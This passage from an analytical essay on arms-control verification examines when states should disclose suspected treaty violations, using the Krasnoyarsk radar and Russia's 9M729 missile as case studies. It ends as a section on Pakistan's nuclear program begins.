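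Allies that only receive intelligence complain instead about late notice. If they hear of a charge the day before it becomes public, their own analysts cannot examine it first, and they may suspect that Washington wants their support for a decision it has already made. Even after an accusation is made, allies can take a long time to trust it. NATO governments did not jointly endorse the American finding about the 9M729 until December 2018, more than four years after Washington published it. In 2024 the United States had at least informed its European allies about the Russian weapon, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Russia’s advances on space-based nuclear weapon alarm the US* (2024).

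Early briefings increase the risk of a leak. If each person who knows a secret has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 20 people, 31% with 75 and 78% with 300. One of the SALT items on "hold" reached at least 75 people in the CIA alone. In practice, a single official who wants to stop a treaty is a greater danger than dozens who do not care. The detecting state might therefore first brief the allies whose support it needs most, and tell the others only when it has nearly decided to go public.

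Congress has also protected some allies from the consequences of a finding. Under another section of the U.S. Code, American agencies generally may not buy from people or companies that contributed to a country's violation. The rule exempts any country that the Director of National Intelligence judges to be cooperating closely on intelligence, even if its compliance is poor.

### When silence becomes acceptance

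Under Article 45 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state that is "aware of the facts" of a breach can lose the right to invoke it by expressly agreeing that the treaty remains in force or by acquiescing through its conduct. Silence is therefore a risk only once the state is aware, which probably requires more than a 60% suspicion, though a formal internal finding would probably be enough.

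The convention does not define acquiescence or set a time limit. Lawyers generally use the word to mean silence when one would expect a state to object. In the best-known example, Siam, now Thailand, received a French map in 1908 that placed the temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia, and it did not protest for decades. In 1962 the International Court of Justice held that Thailand had accepted the map.

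A state that discovers a forbidden radar might say nothing, keep attending the treaty commission and demand that the other side honor the rest of the agreement. After several years, the suspected state could plausibly argue that the radar was no longer a reason to end the treaty. Such arguments are hard to predict, and some lawyers dislike the rule that a state can lose rights through such conduct. In the United Nations' *1549th meeting* (1979), the record of an International Law Commission session, one member doubted that the rule should apply even to states and asked whose conduct would count as that of an international organization. Governments can face a similar problem, as when Kissinger had intelligence that the American delegates in Geneva lacked. A court would probably attribute the knowledge of so senior an official to the state.

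The loss is limited. Acquiescence does not make the radar legal, and the detecting state can still demand its removal. A later, separate breach should provide a new ground for ending the treaty. Article 45 also does not cover withdrawal under a treaty's exit clause, which many arms control agreements have. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

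A confidential protest should normally preserve the detecting state's rights, because acquiescence depends on what the suspected state can reasonably infer, and that state has received the protest. The safest form is a dated note that identifies the activity and the treaty provision and reserves the sender's rights. A vague expression of concern or an unrecorded remark between leaders is weaker. The detecting state should repeat the protest if the reply is unsatisfactory, since one note followed by ten years of normal dealings may begin to look like acceptance.

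The detecting state must also be able to show later that it protested. A complaint made only in a treaty commission may be hard to use as evidence, because the commission's rules may restrict publication, as the Standing Consultative Commission's did. A separate diplomatic note avoids that restriction. An entry in the American compliance report can serve as a public protest, and officials renew it each year while the question remains open.

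## What did public accusation achieve over the Krasnoyarsk radar?

The Krasnoyarsk radar first appeared in an American compliance report in January 1984. The Soviet Union denied the violation for more than five years, then admitted it and agreed to tear the radar down. This is probably the best case for going public, although the accusation was only one of several pressures on Moscow.

### The rule and the radar

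The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. A nationwide defense would need interceptor missiles and large radars to guide them. A state can hide interceptors from satellites by keeping them in storage, but a large radar takes years to build in plain view. The negotiators therefore restricted radars so that each side would have early warning of a forbidden defense. Secretary of State George Shultz later described the restriction to Soviet officials as a kind of insurance policy, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from September 1988.

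Both countries also needed radars to warn them of an attack, but a radar that tracks incoming warheads might also help guide interceptors. Article VI(b) therefore allowed each country new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward", as Nitze and Timbie reminded Shultz in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*. A coastal radar facing the sea can detect warheads early but loses them once they have passed. A radar deep inside the country can follow them toward their targets, when interceptors would need guidance.

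The Soviet radar stood near the village of Abalakovo, north of Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia. It was more than 450 miles from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced northeast across nearly 3,000 miles of Soviet territory, so if it was an early-warning radar, it was plainly illegal.

The treaty allowed large radars anywhere for tracking objects in space, but the two sides had not agreed in 1972 on how to tell a space-tracking radar from one meant for missile defense. Ifft (1988), in *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, blamed this gap for giving the Soviet Union its cover story.

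### From discovery to accusation

An American satellite photographed the radar in July 1983, several years after construction began. Clouds and the long Arctic night had delayed the discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The news leaked almost at once. On 27 July the columnists Rowland Evans and Robert Novak wrote that the radar violated the treaty, and on 5 August the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) said the Reagan administration had been "strangely silent".

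The administration raised the matter that autumn in the Standing Consultative Commission. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar was illegal and asked that construction stop while they discussed it. Starodubov called the charge "groundless" and said the radar would track objects in space, including manned Soviet spacecraft.

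Ellis replied that the radar was in the wrong place to observe spacecraft as they were launched, entered orbit or landed. It also resembled radars that Soviet officials had already identified as early-warning radars, and it filled an obvious gap in their coverage. These details became public when *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) described a secret American report that someone in the administration had leaked.

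On 23 January 1984, President Reagan told Congress that the radar "almost certainly" violated the treaty (Reagan Library, 1984). He probably qualified the charge because the treaty made an exception for space tracking, so whether the radar was allowed depended on its purpose. In the next report, on 1 February 1985, he dropped the qualification and said that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty (Reagan Library, 1985), but construction continued.

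### What officials in Moscow knew

Vitaly Katayev was an engineer and defense industry official who became an adviser to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. His papers at the Hoover Institution include a note about the radar dated 24 December 1986. In it, Katayev (1986) wrote that the building "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b), because its antenna faced into the country to cover missile attack from the northeast. He added that the Soviet Union had repeatedly told the Americans that the radar was for monitoring space.

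Soviet officials kept up the denial for almost three years after one of their own experts had recorded in a note that it was false. The note does not show when Gorbachev understood this. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze said in 1989 that the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters with this station". This account was convenient for leaders who had taken over in 1985, because it blamed their predecessors.

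Shevardnadze knew a good deal about the radar by November 1987, when he, the defense minister, the head of the KGB and three other senior officials signed *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (1987), a paper on how to settle the dispute. They dismissed the other American accusations as biased and untrue, but not the one about the radar. They preferred to trade the radar for concessions on American radars. As a last resort, they would offer to dismantle its equipment if both countries promised to stay in the treaty for 10 years.

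Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) summarizes how two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, later explained the military's decision to build the radar inland. A legal site such as Norilsk, in the far north, had brutal weather and no infrastructure for construction. The defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff settled the argument in favor of Krasnoyarsk, mainly because it was cheaper.

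If this is right, the Soviet Union broke the treaty to save money. Such a violation should be fairly easy to reverse, because the penalty only has to exceed the savings. The reversal took so long partly because backing down had become harder. By the mid-1980s, doing so meant abandoning an expensive building and admitting to years of false statements.

### Why publicity was cheap

The accusation put hardly any intelligence sources at risk. The Soviets already knew that American satellites photographed their territory, and they could not move or hide a building almost 500 feet long. All they could learn from the charge was that a satellite had passed over Abalakovo in clear weather. In April 1987 *Jane's Defence Weekly* published a picture of the site from a commercial satellite service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

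Outsiders could also judge much of the charge for themselves, because it depended on where the radar stood and which way it faced. The United States did not have to reveal an intercepted conversation or ask the public to trust its analysts. American officials expected the unfinished radar to begin operating in 1987 or 1988, so they had several years to press for its removal before it could do any harm.

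Publicity encouraged some people in the United States to favor breaking the ABM Treaty. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 1985 that Pentagon officials wanted "offsetting violations" to compensate for Soviet ones. The treaty had only two members, so publicity could not lead a third to copy the violation.

### How dangerous was the radar?

Officials in the Defense Department thought the radar might be the first piece of a nationwide missile defense. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, said that such radars were the foundation of any territorial defense. Many intelligence analysts were less worried. According to *Radar site in Siberia most critical pact breach* (Kaplan, 1985), a classified 1984 CIA report concluded that this was not a missile defense radar. It pointed the wrong way to track American land-based missiles, and it used a frequency that nuclear explosions could easily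 disrupt. It also had only one face, whereas Soviet missile defense radars had four.

The officials Kaplan spoke to thought the radar was meant to warn of missiles from American submarines in the North Pacific. They guessed that the Soviet Union had built it inland to avoid the frozen ground farther east. Savel'yev and Detinov later gave a similar account. Gordon (1986) reported in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* that the CIA's Robert Gates told Congress that analysts still disagreed about whether the radar would suit a missile defense.

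In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of Congress and their aides visit and photograph the site. They found empty, shoddily built structures with ordinary windows and no protection against a nuclear blast. This made it hard to believe the buildings were designed to direct a battle against incoming nuclear warheads.

Some outsiders read too much into the radar's poor location. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), analysts who favored arms control pointed out that a radar so far inland would give late warning of an attack. They inferred that it must have another purpose, probably guiding weapons against satellites, and called the Soviet explanation "fairly credible". In 1988, 20 senators noted that the site sacrificed at least six minutes of warning, and inferred that the radar was for missile defense. Both groups assumed that Soviet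 planners had chosen the best site for the job, but the planners had apparently chosen the cheapest.

Shultz had a better argument for taking the radar seriously. The restriction on radars was useful because a new one in the interior would be an early sign of a forbidden missile defense. If the United States accepted one as harmless, the next would be a much less useful warning. This argument did not depend on Soviet intentions or on how well the radar was built.

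### The countercharge about Thule

The Soviet Union responded with accusations of its own. It first complained about new American radars in Texas and Georgia. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* explained that this charge was weak because the radars were near the border. The Soviet Union then made a stronger charge, that the United States was replacing old early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland with phased arrays and planning to do the same at Fylingdales Moor in England. Phased arrays steer their beams electronically and can track many objects at once. The treaty restricted them much more tightly than the older type, and neither site was on the border of the United States.

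American officials said that the treaty allowed the old radars to stay and that the United States was only modernizing them. Soviet officials said that a powerful new phased array was a new radar, even if it stood on an old one's site. The treaty's chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, thought the new radars probably violated it, as did his legal adviser, but Sidney Graybeal, another member of the American delegation, defended them.

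The dispute shows that a state accusing another should expect scrutiny of its own conduct. The American radars would have contributed little to a missile defense because they were far from the territory they would have had to defend, but the Soviet Union still complained about them. In September 1988 Shevardnadze offered to drop the complaint about Thule if Soviet experts could visit and found no violation. Shultz replied that a visit would show only what the United States had already said it was doing. The United States did not agree to visits until February 1990, although the Soviet Union had by then admitted Americans to Krasnoyarsk.

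### Who gained from the accusation?

The analysts at the Federation of American Scientists accused Senate conservatives of demanding the 1984 report to help them shelve arms control. They urged the administration to settle the disputes through private negotiation. Some of the accusers did want to end the treaty. The Heritage Foundation had said in August 1983 that the United States should abrogate it unless Moscow could refute the evidence. Other critics of the administration suspected it of preparing to loosen the treaty for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's program to develop missile defenses, including some in space.

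But many of the treaty's defenders agreed that the radar was a violation. Keeny, the head of the Arms Control Association, recalls in his letter *Radar Violation* that Gerard Smith, McGeorge Bundy, Robert McNamara and George Kennan called it one in 1984, before the administration dropped the word "almost" from its accusation. Their agreement was valuable to the administration because nobody could accuse these men of looking for an excuse to abandon the treaty.

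The administration weakened its case by publishing this strong charge together with several weak ones. The January 1984 report covered seven issues, and the administration called the evidence on some of them ambiguous. This made it easier for skeptics to dismiss the whole list as politically motivated.

Some American officials may also have preferred the dispute to a solution. Ifft reported that some members of the American delegation were "full of undisguised glee" when a treaty review conference ended in August 1988 without agreement on the radar.

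### Moscow lowers its price

The Soviet government gradually offered more and asked for less.

| Date | What the Soviet Union offered or did | What it wanted in return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 1985 | Offered to stop construction | An end to the new radars at Thule and Fylingdales |
| October 1987 | Stopped construction | Nothing |
| July 1988 | Offered to dismantle the radar | American adherence to the treaty for nine or ten more years |
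| September 1988 | Offered to turn it into an international space research center | Permission to keep part of the structure |
| May 1989 | Reportedly offered to dismantle it completely | American acceptance of the treaty's traditional meaning, which ruled out testing defenses in space |
| September 1989 | Agreed to dismantle it completely | Nothing |

The July 1988 offer came while Reagan's advisers were debating whether to declare the radar a material breach. Colin Powell, the national security adviser, summarized the arguments for Reagan in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)* (1988). Supporters said that a declaration was the only honest course, and that future presidents could hardly act on less obvious violations if Reagan let this one pass. Opponents replied that no agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty, and that the United States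 might look weak if it declared a breach and then did nothing.

The State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a declaration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. They feared that the Soviet Union could build a nationwide defense fairly quickly if the treaty collapsed. The Pentagon's civilian leaders and the CIA supported a declaration. Reagan compromised by making the radar the main subject of the August conference and ordering a study of possible responses.

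The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* suggested that the threat of a declaration had prompted the Soviet offer. The threat may have affected the timing, but six senior Soviet officials had proposed almost the same bargain as a last resort eight months before the offer.

At the August conference, the chief Soviet arms control official, Viktor Karpov, privately told the American delegation's leader, General William Burns, that the radar was in the wrong place. A month earlier, he had publicly denied a violation. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he also suggested that the Soviet Union might destroy the radar, and asked the Americans not to "rub its nose in it". Six days later he said that he had no authority to promise this and that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed it. At the end of the conference, the United States declared that new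 nuclear arms agreements would be impossible while the radar stood.

The two governments then argued over how much of the radar the Soviet Union had to dismantle. Soviet negotiators wanted to remove the transmitter's antenna and keep its building, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* on a meeting that September. The Americans wanted both antennas and both buildings destroyed, because the Soviet Union could restore the radar quickly if it kept the buildings.

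In September 1989 Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that the radar was for early warning and that the Soviet Union would dismantle it. A month later he told the Soviet parliament that the station, as big as the Egyptian pyramids, had been "an open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

### Why did the Soviet Union give way?

The Soviet Union kept building the radar for almost four years after the public accusation, which may also have made retreat harder. Shevardnadze told Shultz that his government would have preferred confidential talks, but that an "uproar of accusations" had forced it to answer in public. Yuri Roslyakov, a Soviet negotiator, told Ifft that the radar was a "stupid mistake", that those responsible were dead, and that Moscow would accept no solution that humiliated Gorbachev. Negotiators often say such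 things to get better terms. Still, these officials were readier to concede the facts in private, as Kurizaki's theory of private threats would predict.

Publicity made it hard for the American government to accept anything short of the radar's removal. In 1987 the Senate voted overwhelmingly, and the House unanimously, to support the finding that the radar was a violation. A president who signed another treaty while the radar was still standing would have had trouble getting the Senate to approve it.

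The refusal to sign new treaties threatened the one Gorbachev most wanted, START, which would cut long-range nuclear weapons. Podvig (2013), who studied Soviet documents from the period, describes the leadership as eager to move to arms reductions. But Soviet officials had some reason to doubt the threat, because the United States had signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987 with the radar still in place. In September 1988, Roslyakov was still suggesting that Moscow might do better to wait for the next president. President George H. W. Bush took office in January 1989 and kept the demand, and by that September the Soviet Union had stopped asking for anything in return. This timing suggests that withholding START did more than publicity to end the violation.

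Gorbachev's own policy must have mattered too. Ustinov had died in 1984, and Gorbachev could correct the mistake without blaming himself. Shevardnadze presented the admission as proof that the Soviet Union now admitted and corrected its mistakes in foreign policy. But Gorbachev had been in power for two and a half years before construction stopped, and his officials then spent almost two more trying to get something in return. They would not have bargained for so long if they had simply wanted to be honest.

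The most plausible explanation combines these causes. Gorbachev wanted a treaty that the United States would not sign while the radar stood, and the public record made it politically damaging for any American president to relent. Reagan could have set the same condition in private, and Gorbachev might then have found it easier to accept. But newspapers reported the radar within weeks of its discovery, so Reagan could not have kept the whole dispute private.

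## Why did pressure over the 9M729 missile fail?

Russia never gave up the 9M729 cruise missile. The United States complained about it privately from 2013 and publicly from 2014, then left the treaty that banned it in 2019. The Soviet Union had agreed to tear down the Krasnoyarsk radar about six years after an American satellite found it, but the evidence against the missile was harder to show because a satellite picture of a missile in its launch tube doesn't reveal its range.

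### The range problem

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, whatever warheads they carried. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under the treaty and inspected each other's sites until 2001, after which each had to rely on its own intelligence.

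The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains that the treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance it had flown in a test, and a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel. A cruise missile able to fly 2,000 kilometers was therefore illegal even if it had never flown more than 400. This definition prevented a state from hiding a cruise missile's range by testing it over short distances, but it also made violations harder to prove. An observer who watches a cruise missile fly 450 kilometers cannot tell how much fuel it had left when it landed. To estimate its range, the observer also needs to know the missile's weight and how much fuel it can hold.

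The treaty did not restrict missiles launched from ships or aircraft, which may closely resemble forbidden ones. A state could even test them on land, as long as the launcher was fixed, was used only for tests and looked different from an operational one.

American officials accused Russia of exploiting this exception. In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a November 2018 statement to reporters, Coats said Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher. The long flights would have been legal for a naval missile and the short ones for a short-range ground missile, so to prove a violation the United States had to show that a single type of missile had made both. Proof might come from signals the missile sent during its tests, design documents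 or somebody inside the program, all sources a government would hesitate to expose.

### Eleven years of disclosure

The United States revealed what it knew in stages, mostly as the Congressional Research Service describes them:

| Date | Who was told | What they learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 2008 | Nobody outside the American government | American intelligence was watching cruise missile tests at Kapustin Yar in western Russia |
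| Late 2011 | Members of Congress | The administration had concerns about Russian compliance |
| May 2013 | The Russian government | The United States suspected a violation |
| January 2014 | A NATO committee, and soon the press | The suspicion concerned tests of a cruise missile |
| July 2014 | President Putin, in a letter from President Obama, and the public | The United States had formally found a violation, but it published no evidence and did not name the missile |
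| November 2016 | Delegations to the treaty commission | Both sides probably set out their complaints, but neither published the details |
| Late 2017 | The public | The missile's Russian designation was 9M729 |
| November 2018 | The public | Russia had split its tests between fixed and mobile launchers |
| December 2018 | Russia and the public | NATO endorsed the finding, and the United States declared a material breach |
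| February 2019 | Russia and the other treaty parties | The United States would withdraw in six months, which it did on 2 August |

Some members of Congress thought the Obama administration had waited too long. In February 2014 Senators Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte asked whether it had kept quiet during the Senate debate on New START, a 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, to protect that treaty. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department official responsible for arms control, gave a different explanation in 2015. She testified that the United States had known about the tests in 2008 but learned only later in the series that the missile was meant for ground launch.

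Coats's account supports her, because long flights from a fixed launcher would have looked like legal tests of a naval missile. But this does not fully explain why the administration waited about 18 months after briefing Congress before it approached Moscow. The administration may have used the time to strengthen its evidence, or may have wanted to avoid a quarrel.

Because the 2014 finding did not name the missile, experts outside the government had to guess. Some suspected the R-500, a shorter-range cruise missile, and others a ballistic missile called the RS-26. Some thought Russia had tested a naval missile from the wrong kind of launcher, which would have been a much less serious breach. American officials eventually ruled out all three. Meanwhile, Russia could deny the charge without explaining any particular weapon.

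The United States was also slow to use the treaty's Special Verification Commission. Either side could call a meeting that the other had to attend, but the United States did not call one until October 2016, more than three years after its first complaint. The press reported that month that Russia was already producing more missiles than it needed for testing. The commission met in November without settling the dispute, and Russia began deploying the missile in December. A second meeting a year later did not settle it either.

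### What had Washington told Moscow?

Russia complained throughout that the United States had given it nothing to investigate. In November 2018, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov was still saying that Washington had supplied no objective data, according to TASS's *US provides no objective data on Russia’s alleged breach of INF Treaty* (2018).

The State Department had answered this complaint in its 2017 compliance report by listing what it had told Russia in private. The list included Russia's internal designation for the vehicle that carried the launcher, the names of the companies that developed and produced the missile and launcher, and the coordinates of the tests. The United States had also described Russia's attempts to disguise the program and said the missile was neither the R-500 nor the RS-26.

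*A Russian View of the U.S. INF Withdrawal* (2019), a working paper from a research center at the University of Maryland, holds that Russia learned which missile was in dispute only in late 2017, and that Washington had until then refused to specify the type for fear of exposing a source. Ryabkov also argued that Russia had tested many kinds of missiles from various launch pads in the area the Americans identified, according to TASS's *Diplomat says Russia got no response from US over INF Treaty talks*.

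Russian officials could very likely identify the missile. If they had the list the State Department described, they could have asked the companies what they had flown from that vehicle at those coordinates. RFE/RL reported that the Russians had rejected the American data as unconvincing, which suggests they had received some. But the United States never published the underlying material, so outsiders cannot judge how precise it was.

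In late 2017 the Trump administration published the missile's name, 9M729. (The Congressional Research Service dates this to late November, while The Diplomat (2018) says an official confirmed the name in a December speech.) This made it much harder for Russia to keep denying that the missile existed. Russia then acknowledged the missile but said it could not fly far enough to break the treaty. Publishing the name may have endangered a source, since satellites cannot photograph an internal designation. The United States gained an admission, but Russia did not change its conduct.

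The argument then moved to the tests. *A Russian View of the U.S. INF Withdrawal* says that Russia gave the United States full information on when and how far it had tested the missile. Ryabkov said the missile had flown to its maximum range on 18 September 2017 and covered less than 480 kilometers. According to Coats, however, Russia still refused to answer questions about the long flights from a fixed launcher, which were the core of the American case. A short flight in 2017 could not refute that case, because the treaty limited the range a cruise missile was capable of, not just the distance Russia chose to fly it.

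Coats also accused Russia of asking for details to learn how the United States had detected the violation. But an innocent government might have asked the same questions, so Russia's silence about the long flights is better evidence of bad faith.

### How NATO came to agree

European governments had the most to fear from the missile, but they took years to accuse Russia jointly. At summits in 2014 and 2016, NATO only called on Russia to comply with the treaty. In December 2017, it said the United States was complying and urged Russia to address concerns about its missile. In July 2018, it said "the most plausible assessment" was that Russia was violating the treaty.

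On 20 October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. This seemed to surprise the allies, many of whom expressed concern at a NATO meeting five days later, according to *US–Russian nuclear arms control and disarmament*, a SIPRI yearbook chapter by Topychkanov, Kile and Davis. European governments then persuaded Washington to give Russia another 60 days.

In late November the Dutch foreign and defense ministers told their parliament that the Netherlands could "independently confirm" that Russia had developed the missile and was introducing it (The Moscow Times, 2018). On 4 December NATO's foreign ministers dropped the cautious wording, concluding that the 9M729 violated the treaty and supporting the American finding of a material breach (UK government, *NATO Foreign Ministers' statement*).

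Better evidence probably helped the allies agree, since the Dutch said they had confirmed the charge themselves and NATO's statements had begun to get firmer before Trump's announcement. But the announcement also gave the allies a new reason to agree, because the treaty was likely to end whatever they said and an open split would have helped Russia blame the United States. The timing of the joint statement is therefore poor evidence of when each government became convinced.

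### Russia's countercharges

Russia in turn accused the United States of three violations. It objected first to the target missiles that the United States fired to test its missile defenses, because some of these targets used engines from old long-range missiles. The charge was weak because the treaty allowed older rocket stages for research and the targets had never carried weapons.

Russia's second charge concerned armed drones. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays in the air mainly through aerodynamic lift, and it banned ground-launched ones that delivered weapons. A large armed drone comes close to fitting that definition. The United States replied that a drone carries weapons, returns and lands, while a cruise missile destroys itself. This is a sensible reading of the treaty's purpose, but the wording gave Russia some basis for the charge.

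Russia's strongest complaint was about an American missile defense site in Romania. The site used a version of the Mk-41 launcher, which on warships can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles as well as defensive interceptors. American officials said that the land version lacked the software and equipment to fire a Tomahawk and that nobody had tested it with a ground-launched cruise missile. Russia could not confirm from satellite pictures that the software and equipment were missing, just as the United States could not see how much fuel a 9M729 held. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Washington might take steps to reassure Russia even though the treaty did not require them.

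None of these charges made the 9M729 legal. They helped Russia mainly by letting it present the dispute as two countries accusing each other and ask for something in return for showing its missile.

### The missile on display

A visit by experts might have helped settle the question of the missile's range. A January 2018 article in The Moscow Times proposed that Russia exhibit a 9M729 to American specialists under procedures agreed in the treaty commission. The specialists could examine the size of its fuel tank while Russia protected details unrelated to range. The United States and Russia had held similar exhibitions under other treaties.

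Russia proposed something like this a year later, when the two governments met in Geneva on 15 January 2019. According to press reports, it offered to display the missile and show that it could not fly a forbidden distance. In return, the United States would show that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The American delegation refused. Its leader, Under Secretary of State Andrea Thompson, said an inspection could not confirm how far the missile could travel and that Russia had to destroy it.

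Thompson was right that one exhibit could not settle everything, because Russia might have shown a missile with a smaller fuel tank than those it had deployed. But a large tank would have been damaging evidence against Russia, and a small one would have given inspectors a design to compare with other missiles. An early exhibition, followed by checks on deployed missiles, could have been useful, but by January 2019 the United States had only 18 days left before its deadline.

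On 23 January Russia displayed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés. A Russian general said that the 9M729 could fly 480 kilometers, 10 kilometers less than the older 9M728, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, in Effort to Defuse U.S. Nuclear Dispute, Displays New Missile*. Russia attributed the new missile's greater length to a larger warhead and guidance system. American and other NATO officials stayed away, calling the event public relations. Those who attended could not measure the fuel tank to check the claimed range.

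### What happened in Ukraine

After the treaty ended, Russia declared a moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles. Western governments replied that Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In early August 2025, the Russian Foreign Ministry announced the end of the moratorium (The Moscow Times, 2025).

That October Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine. A second senior Ukrainian official said Russia had launched it 23 times since 21 August and twice in 2022, according to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). A military source said one missile had flown more than 1,200 kilometers on 5 October.

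Ukraine has an interest in publicizing such attacks, but there is also physical evidence. Reuters examined pictures of debris from a strike that day on Lapaiivka, a village in western Ukraine more than 600 kilometers from Russian territory. Two fragments were marked 9M729. Jeffrey Lewis, an American missile expert, found the engine and other parts consistent with what he expected of that missile. If Russia launched it from its own territory, it flew well beyond the 480-kilometer maximum range Russia had claimed.

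This makes the American accusation considerably more credible, though it does not prove what the missile could do in 2014. The treaty had lapsed six years before the strike, so Russia could legally have extended the missile's range in the meantime. But a longer range would probably have required more room for fuel, and by Russia's account the missile's extra length already held a bigger warhead and guidance system. The simpler explanation is that the missile had a long range from the start. The two reported launches in 2022, if they took place, also suggest that Russia had the missile ready for use during its own moratorium.

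Russia has also used another intermediate-range missile, the ballistic Oreshnik. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia carries out massive attack on Kyiv region, including Oreshnik missile strike* (2026) counts three strikes, in November 2024, January 2026 and May 2026. The first came about nine months before the moratorium ended. The strikes show that Russia's interest in missiles of this class extends beyond the 9M729, though they are not evidence of that missile's range.

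### Why did Russia keep the missile?

Russia had wanted to leave the treaty for years. Thompson (2019) told the Senate in *The Future of Arms Control Post-Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* that senior Russian officials had suggested a joint withdrawal as early as 2004. In 2007 Putin publicly called the treaty outdated, as the Dutch ministers Blok and Bijleveld-Schouten noted in their letter to parliament. That year the defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave so that it could deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. Russia also proposed opening the treaty to every country with such missiles. The United States supported the idea, but no other country joined.

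Thompson concluded that Russia preferred the missile to the treaty. She was defending the American withdrawal, so her judgment alone would be weak evidence, but the Russian statements from 2007 support it. They also help explain why threatening to end the treaty had so little effect.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Russia valued having the missile at 10 if the United States remained bound by the treaty and at 6 if neither side was bound, and valued complying at 4. Russia would then cheat secretly for as long as it could. If the United States exposed the violation and withdrew, Russia's payoff would fall from 10 to 6, but complying would reduce it to 4. Only an additional penalty worth more than 2 would make Russia give up the missile. This is Iklé's old problem of what to do after detecting a violation, made harder because the obvious response, ending the treaty, also freed Russia from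 it.

The additional penalties were late and fairly mild. In December 2017, more than three years after the public finding, the Trump administration announced economic measures against organizations involved in making the 9M729. It also began research on an American ground-launched missile. The treaty allowed this research as long as the United States did not produce or test the missile. Both measures were to stop if Russia complied. But Thompson acknowledged in 2019 that the United States could not field such a missile immediately and that it was too early to discuss where to base it. In June 2019, NATO said it had no intention of putting new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe.

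Much stronger pressure had produced the treaty. NATO began deploying American intermediate-range missiles in Western Europe in 1983, and the Soviet Union accepted a complete ban four years later. The United States had also been able to withhold START over the Krasnoyarsk radar. It withheld nothing of similar value to Russia over the 9M729. Both governments kept carrying out New START, which also served American interests.

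Complaining earlier might have helped a little. Russia had been testing the missile for about five years before the United States first complained, and by then it had spent money and given officials a reason to defend the project. But Russia did not finish its flight tests until about 2015 or deploy the missile until December 2016, so it still had time to stop. And if the United States had complained in 2009, Russia could plausibly have replied that this was a naval missile. Gottemoeller argued in December 2015 that exposure had at least kept Russia from deploying it. This may have been true for a time, but Russia may also have needed until the following year to produce the missile.

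Vague accusations probably made it easier for Russia to resist the pressure. If the United States had named the missile in 2014, Russia would have had to defend a particular weapon, and allies might have joined in sooner. But more detail might not have changed the outcome. Russia changed its story after the United States published the missile's name, but it kept the missile, even after NATO unanimously endorsed the charge.

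The final ultimatum would have been hard for any Russian leader to accept. It gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance, which Washington said meant destroying all 9M729 missiles, launchers and support equipment. Doing so would have amounted to admitting years of false denials. Russia also had reason to doubt that compliance would save the treaty. Trump had already announced the withdrawal, and he had justified it partly by citing China's missiles, which Russia could not control. Ryabkov said in January 2019 that Washington had called its decision final.

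But the ultimatum can explain only the last two months of a dispute that lasted more than five years. During most of that time, Russia could have invited American experts to examine the missile without destroying anything. The offer reported from Geneva came almost three months after Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty.

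## What did American silence about Pakistan's nuclear program gain and cost?

In the 1980s the United States had much more to withhold from Pakistan than it later had from Russia over the 9M729 missile. It was giving Pakistan about $600 million a year in military and economic aid, and Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, also wanted American F-16 fighters. American officials knew that Zia was seeking a nuclear weapon and repeatedly told him so. But they said little about it in public, and the aid continued until 1990.

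### What Washington wanted from Pakistan

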